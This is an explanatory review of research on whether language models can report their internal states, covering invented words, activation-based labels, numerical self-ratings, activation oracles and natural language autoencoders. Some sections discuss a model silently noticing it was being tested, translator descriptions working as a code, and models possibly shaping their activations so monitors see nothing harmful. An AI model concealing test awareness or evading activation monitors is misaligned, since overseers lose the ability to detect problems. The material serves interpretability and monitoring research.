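Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the answers used to teach it a new word for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average to 15.8 sentences, 65% of the way to the training average. The same request cut the median length of answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in a way that people would not expect from their meaning.

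Longer descriptions worked much better than synonyms:

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 25% |

To produce each long description, Gemma answered twelve questions about the new word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into one prompt. Gemini could also pick up patterns in how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", because Gemma used that word more often in its answers. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect patterns Gemini picked up in Gemma's behaviour rather than what Gemma reported.

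A weakness of plug-in evaluation is that a description can pass by causing roughly the right behaviour without describing the concept accurately. This happened with wrong answers, where the description was an instruction to reply with things like a randomly chosen word or a string of characters. Following it made the model's answers even worse than the training answers, so the score exceeded 100%.

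Most of these concepts have familiar names, but one covers answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. When the prompt used a new word for this concept, 67% of answers fit it, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore capture a concept that is hard to name, although this experiment measured control over the answers, not whether the model could describe the concept.

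Gemma could read the new words but not write them, because the researchers left them out of the tokens it could produce, so it could not use them to report its own state. If a model had learned its grader's preferences, researchers could still train a new word on answers the grader scored highly, then ask the model what the word means. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt says that researchers do not know when such descriptions succeed, and asks whether they are less likely to succeed for concepts that depend less on particular words. New words would be most useful for those concepts.

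### Labels learned from examples

A label can also get its meaning from examples of the state itself. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it.

They gave models such as Llama-3.1-8B sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the tokens at one layer and measured how far the average pointed in a chosen direction *v*:

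score = *v* · average activation

They labeled high scores 1 and low scores 0. The prompt contained many sentences with their labels, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. It did not include an explanation of what the labels meant.

The researchers tried a direction from a classifier trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. They also tried principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the model's activations vary along them. Most of these components overlapped little with the morality direction and had no clear meaning.

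Llama learned the labels for the morality direction fastest and most accurately. It also learned labels for the principal components, and did better on those that accounted for more of the variation. On every direction, it did worse than an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of their internal state, and that a clear meaning makes a direction easier to report.

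If that is right, Llama learned to report directions that nobody had named. But each label also depends on the sentence, so the model might have learned to predict it from the text. Singh and colleagues tested this with classifiers that saw only the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers predicted the labels for the first principal component at least as accurately as the model did, and the researchers report similar results for other components. A direction with no obvious meaning could correlate with something as simple as sentence length.

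Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the classifier that defined the morality direction. The new direction was still a definite direction in the model's activations, but it no longer matched a property of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly they held a fact when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma-3-27B chose the right one of three categories for the strength of its belief in the true answer 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

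These results remove most of the evidence that the models were reading their own activations. They do not prove that the models used only the text, because a classifier's success shows only that the text was sufficient. The shuffled direction, like a random vector, is a poor stand-in for an unnamed state that the model uses. A better test would keep the text the same and inject one of two unnamed directions known to affect the model's choices. The prompt would show examples labelled A and B, and the model could work out the next label only from its internal state.

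### Ratings on a numerical scale

A number can express a difference of degree that words describe poorly. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with the outputs of linear probes for the same states. They built each probe by instructing a model to answer in contrasting ways, such as happily and sadly, and comparing its activations.

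Models tend to repeat the same few digits, so Martorell and Bianchi used the probabilities of all ten:

rating = 0 × *p*(0) + 1 × *p*(1) + … + 9 × *p*(9)

In one conversation, for example, LLaMA 3.1 8B answered "5", but this formula gave a rating of 5.29. The extra detail comes from the model's output probabilities, so someone reading only the answer would not see it.

The first version of the study, *Quantitative Introspection*, found that LLaMA-3.2-3B's ratings in 40 conversations correlated with the probe's score for its previous answer, with correlations from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. Shifting the model's activations along a probe's direction also changed its ratings, and the paper interpreted this as evidence of causal introspection.

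The revised version, from October 2026, covers eight models and 100 conversations with each. It also measures the state again after the question, at the point where the model begins its answer. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation in the probe score, after an adjustment for trends over the conversation:

| State | Probe score before the question | Probe score after the question |
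|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Asking the question changed the state, moving the probe scores by an average of 1.1 to 5.3 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous answer moved them by similar amounts, so the subject of the question was not the cause. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last answer barely helped.

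Martorell and Bianchi do not explain why their conclusion changed, but a comparison of the two designs suggests an answer. The first steering test showed that ratings depended on the probe's direction, but did not separate the state before the question from the state after it. In the revised version, the researchers steered LLaMA-3.2-3B at different points:

| State | Steering before the question | Steering from the question on |
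|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.01 points | 0.47 points |
| Interest | 0.02 points | 0.64 points |
| Focus | 0.81 points | 1.86 points |
| Impulsivity | 0.04 points | 1.36 points |

Changing the earlier state had almost no effect on the rating, except for focus. The original steering result could therefore be correct without showing that the model reported the state it was in before it was asked.

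The high correlations in the first version are harder to explain. They combined all ten turns, so shared drift in the ratings and probe scores over a conversation could have contributed to them, but it cannot explain the correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 in the first turn alone. The revised version also used new conversations and built its probes differently, so no single change clearly accounts for the weaker relationship.

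The ratings also did not reliably distinguish one state from another. The probe for the state in the question had the strongest relationship with the rating, out of four probes, in 9 of 32 cases, and chance would give 8. Larger models were no better at this or at reporting the state they were in before the question.

Some of the disturbance may come from the format, since the model was told to answer every question with only a number. A rating scale also still requires the researcher to name the state that the model should rate, so for an unnamed state it would need a new word or a set of labelled examples.

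### Translating activations into English

Another approach trains a second model to read the original model's activations, leaving the original unchanged. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take a target model's activations and answer questions about them in English. In one example, the target had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the secret word and the target's aim. Oracles trained on narrow tasks could answer questions about quite different ones, and more varied training data improved them further.

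An oracle answers only what someone asks, so it depends on the researcher knowing what to look for. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not need a question. They use two models:

state *h* → verbalizer → English description → reconstructor → rebuilt state *ĥ*

The verbalizer turns an activation vector into a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a recipe for Qwen3-8B in which both begin as copies of the target model. They first learn from examples, then train together. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when the rebuilt state is closer to the original:

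reward = −(average squared difference between the numbers in *h* and *ĥ*)

In principle, the method does not require anyone to decide in advance which concepts to look for. When Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model had registered it was being tested but had not said so. A model's silence is therefore not good evidence that it didn't notice a test.

Test scenarios can look artificial, so the verbalizer might have recovered the text of the scenario and inferred for itself that it was a test. The finding is more plausible because Gurnee and colleagues also report that models can represent being in an evaluation. Researchers could check a particular case by giving the same transcript to a model with no access to Claude's activations. If that model also mentioned a test, the verbalizer's description would be weaker evidence about Claude.

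### What the words fail to carry

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers can use reconstruction to assess how much of the original state a description retains. This might show how much of a state English can express. If the reconstructor can rebuild the state from the description, the description must have carried enough information to identify it; otherwise, something was lost.

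Suppose that a state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and that a description conveys the first but not the second. The reconstructor returns (3, 0). One way to measure the loss is:

share lost = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / ‖*h*‖² = 16 / 25 = 64%

A state without a ready label might show up as an unusually large loss. But the loss could also occur because the verbalizer omitted something it could have described, the description was too short, or the reconstructor decoded it incorrectly. The 64% loss was measured for this pair of models only, so a different English description might preserve more.

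A small loss can also mislead, because the measure weights each number in the vector by its size, not by its effect on behaviour. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, a small component of each concept vector had most of the effect on what Claude reported. A description could miss that component and still score well. To see whether the missing part matters, researchers could put the rebuilt state back into the model and check whether it behaves as it did with the original state.

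The words may also work as a code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the state. If "purple" always led the reconstructor to the right vector, the verbalizer could get a high reward by writing "purple" for a state that had nothing to do with colour. Initial training on ordinary English and a penalty keep the descriptions fluent, but fluent sentences can still serve as a code. The word "lack" was a milder example, because it affected Gemma in a way that its dictionary meaning does not explain.

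*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an early experiment by Chalnev that illustrates how text can identify a state without describing it well. Descriptions of activations picked out the right one from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. Chalnev took the high figure mostly as a sign that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

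### Descriptions that restate the text or invent details

A translator's output might also contain little that researchers could not learn from the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), by Li and colleagues, compared earlier translators with a model that was given only the target model's input text. On fact-extraction tasks, the text-only model did as well or better. The paper also describes training a separate model to recover the input text from an activation, then answering questions from the recovered text. If this works as well as the translator, the translator may also be recovering the input text and answering from it.

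The usual training makes this more likely. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. A verbalizer that only summarised the text would therefore be doing much of what it was first trained to do.

Secret-word tests partly answer the objection, because the word never appears in the target's text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, but they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is better evidence than a summary of the prompt would be, but it is not conclusive, because someone who read only the hints might also guess the word.

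In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in an analogy, subtracting the vector for one word and adding those for others. The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. The combined vector did not come from any single text, so the verbalizer could not have described it just by recovering the input. But the result was still a familiar word, so this does not show that the method works for states that have no word.

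*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* compares what a model can answer from descriptions of its activations with what it can answer from the text itself. One test uses English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers ask Qwen3-8B for the writer's native language in 32 ways, giving it either the essay or descriptions of the activations it had while reading the essay. If Qwen answered correctly from the descriptions but could not do so from the essay, that would show that the translator had brought out information that asking Qwen directly did not.

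Translators can also hallucinate specific claims that the activations do not support. The reconstruction reward does little to prevent this. If a verbalizer added "the model is being deceptive" to many descriptions, the reconstructor could learn to ignore the phrase and rebuild the states just as accurately, but a person reading the descriptions might be misled.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* separates identifying an activation from deciding whether a claim about it is true. To monitor a model for deception, a translator has to score "the model is deceiving the user" above its opposite when the model is deceptive, and below it when the model is honest. A method called StateWitness scores deception by comparing the two possible answers. Researchers still need cases where they know the truth to check whether the comparison is accurate.

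In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey writes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on translation tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This limited use fits the research on these tools, since a doubtful reading can still help an investigator decide where to look.

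### Whose report a translation is

A translator's output is not a self-report in the ordinary sense, because the target model neither receives the question nor produces the words. The translator has its own weights, so its output is another model's description of the target, even if the two models are very similar.

The comparison with a twin matters because a translator often starts as a copy of its target. It may be able to decode the target's activations partly because it once used the same ones. But further training changes the translator and may enable it to express information that the original model could never have put into words. A correct translation shows that the information was present and that English can express it, but not that the target could have reported it.

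For safety, it may not matter who produces the description as long as it is accurate. The target model cannot simply decline to answer a translator, but it might be able to change the activations that the translator reads. Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with scores and asked them to imitate one of the labels. Llama-3.1-70B sometimes pushed its activations along the morality direction beyond their normal range while writing new sentences. The effect was much smaller when the model processed a fixed sentence. Singh and colleagues reply that models may have done this by controlling what they wrote, which nobody disputes they can do. Even so, a monitor that reads activations could miss a problem if the model can produce text that makes its activations look harmless.

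Translators have the same limitation as the models they read, because they have to use words. A translator may describe an unlabeled state using the nearest familiar concept, without indicating that anything is missing. Researchers could check this by asking people to match the descriptions to two unnamed states that affect a model's choices differently. If people did no better than chance, the descriptions would have left out an important difference between the states.
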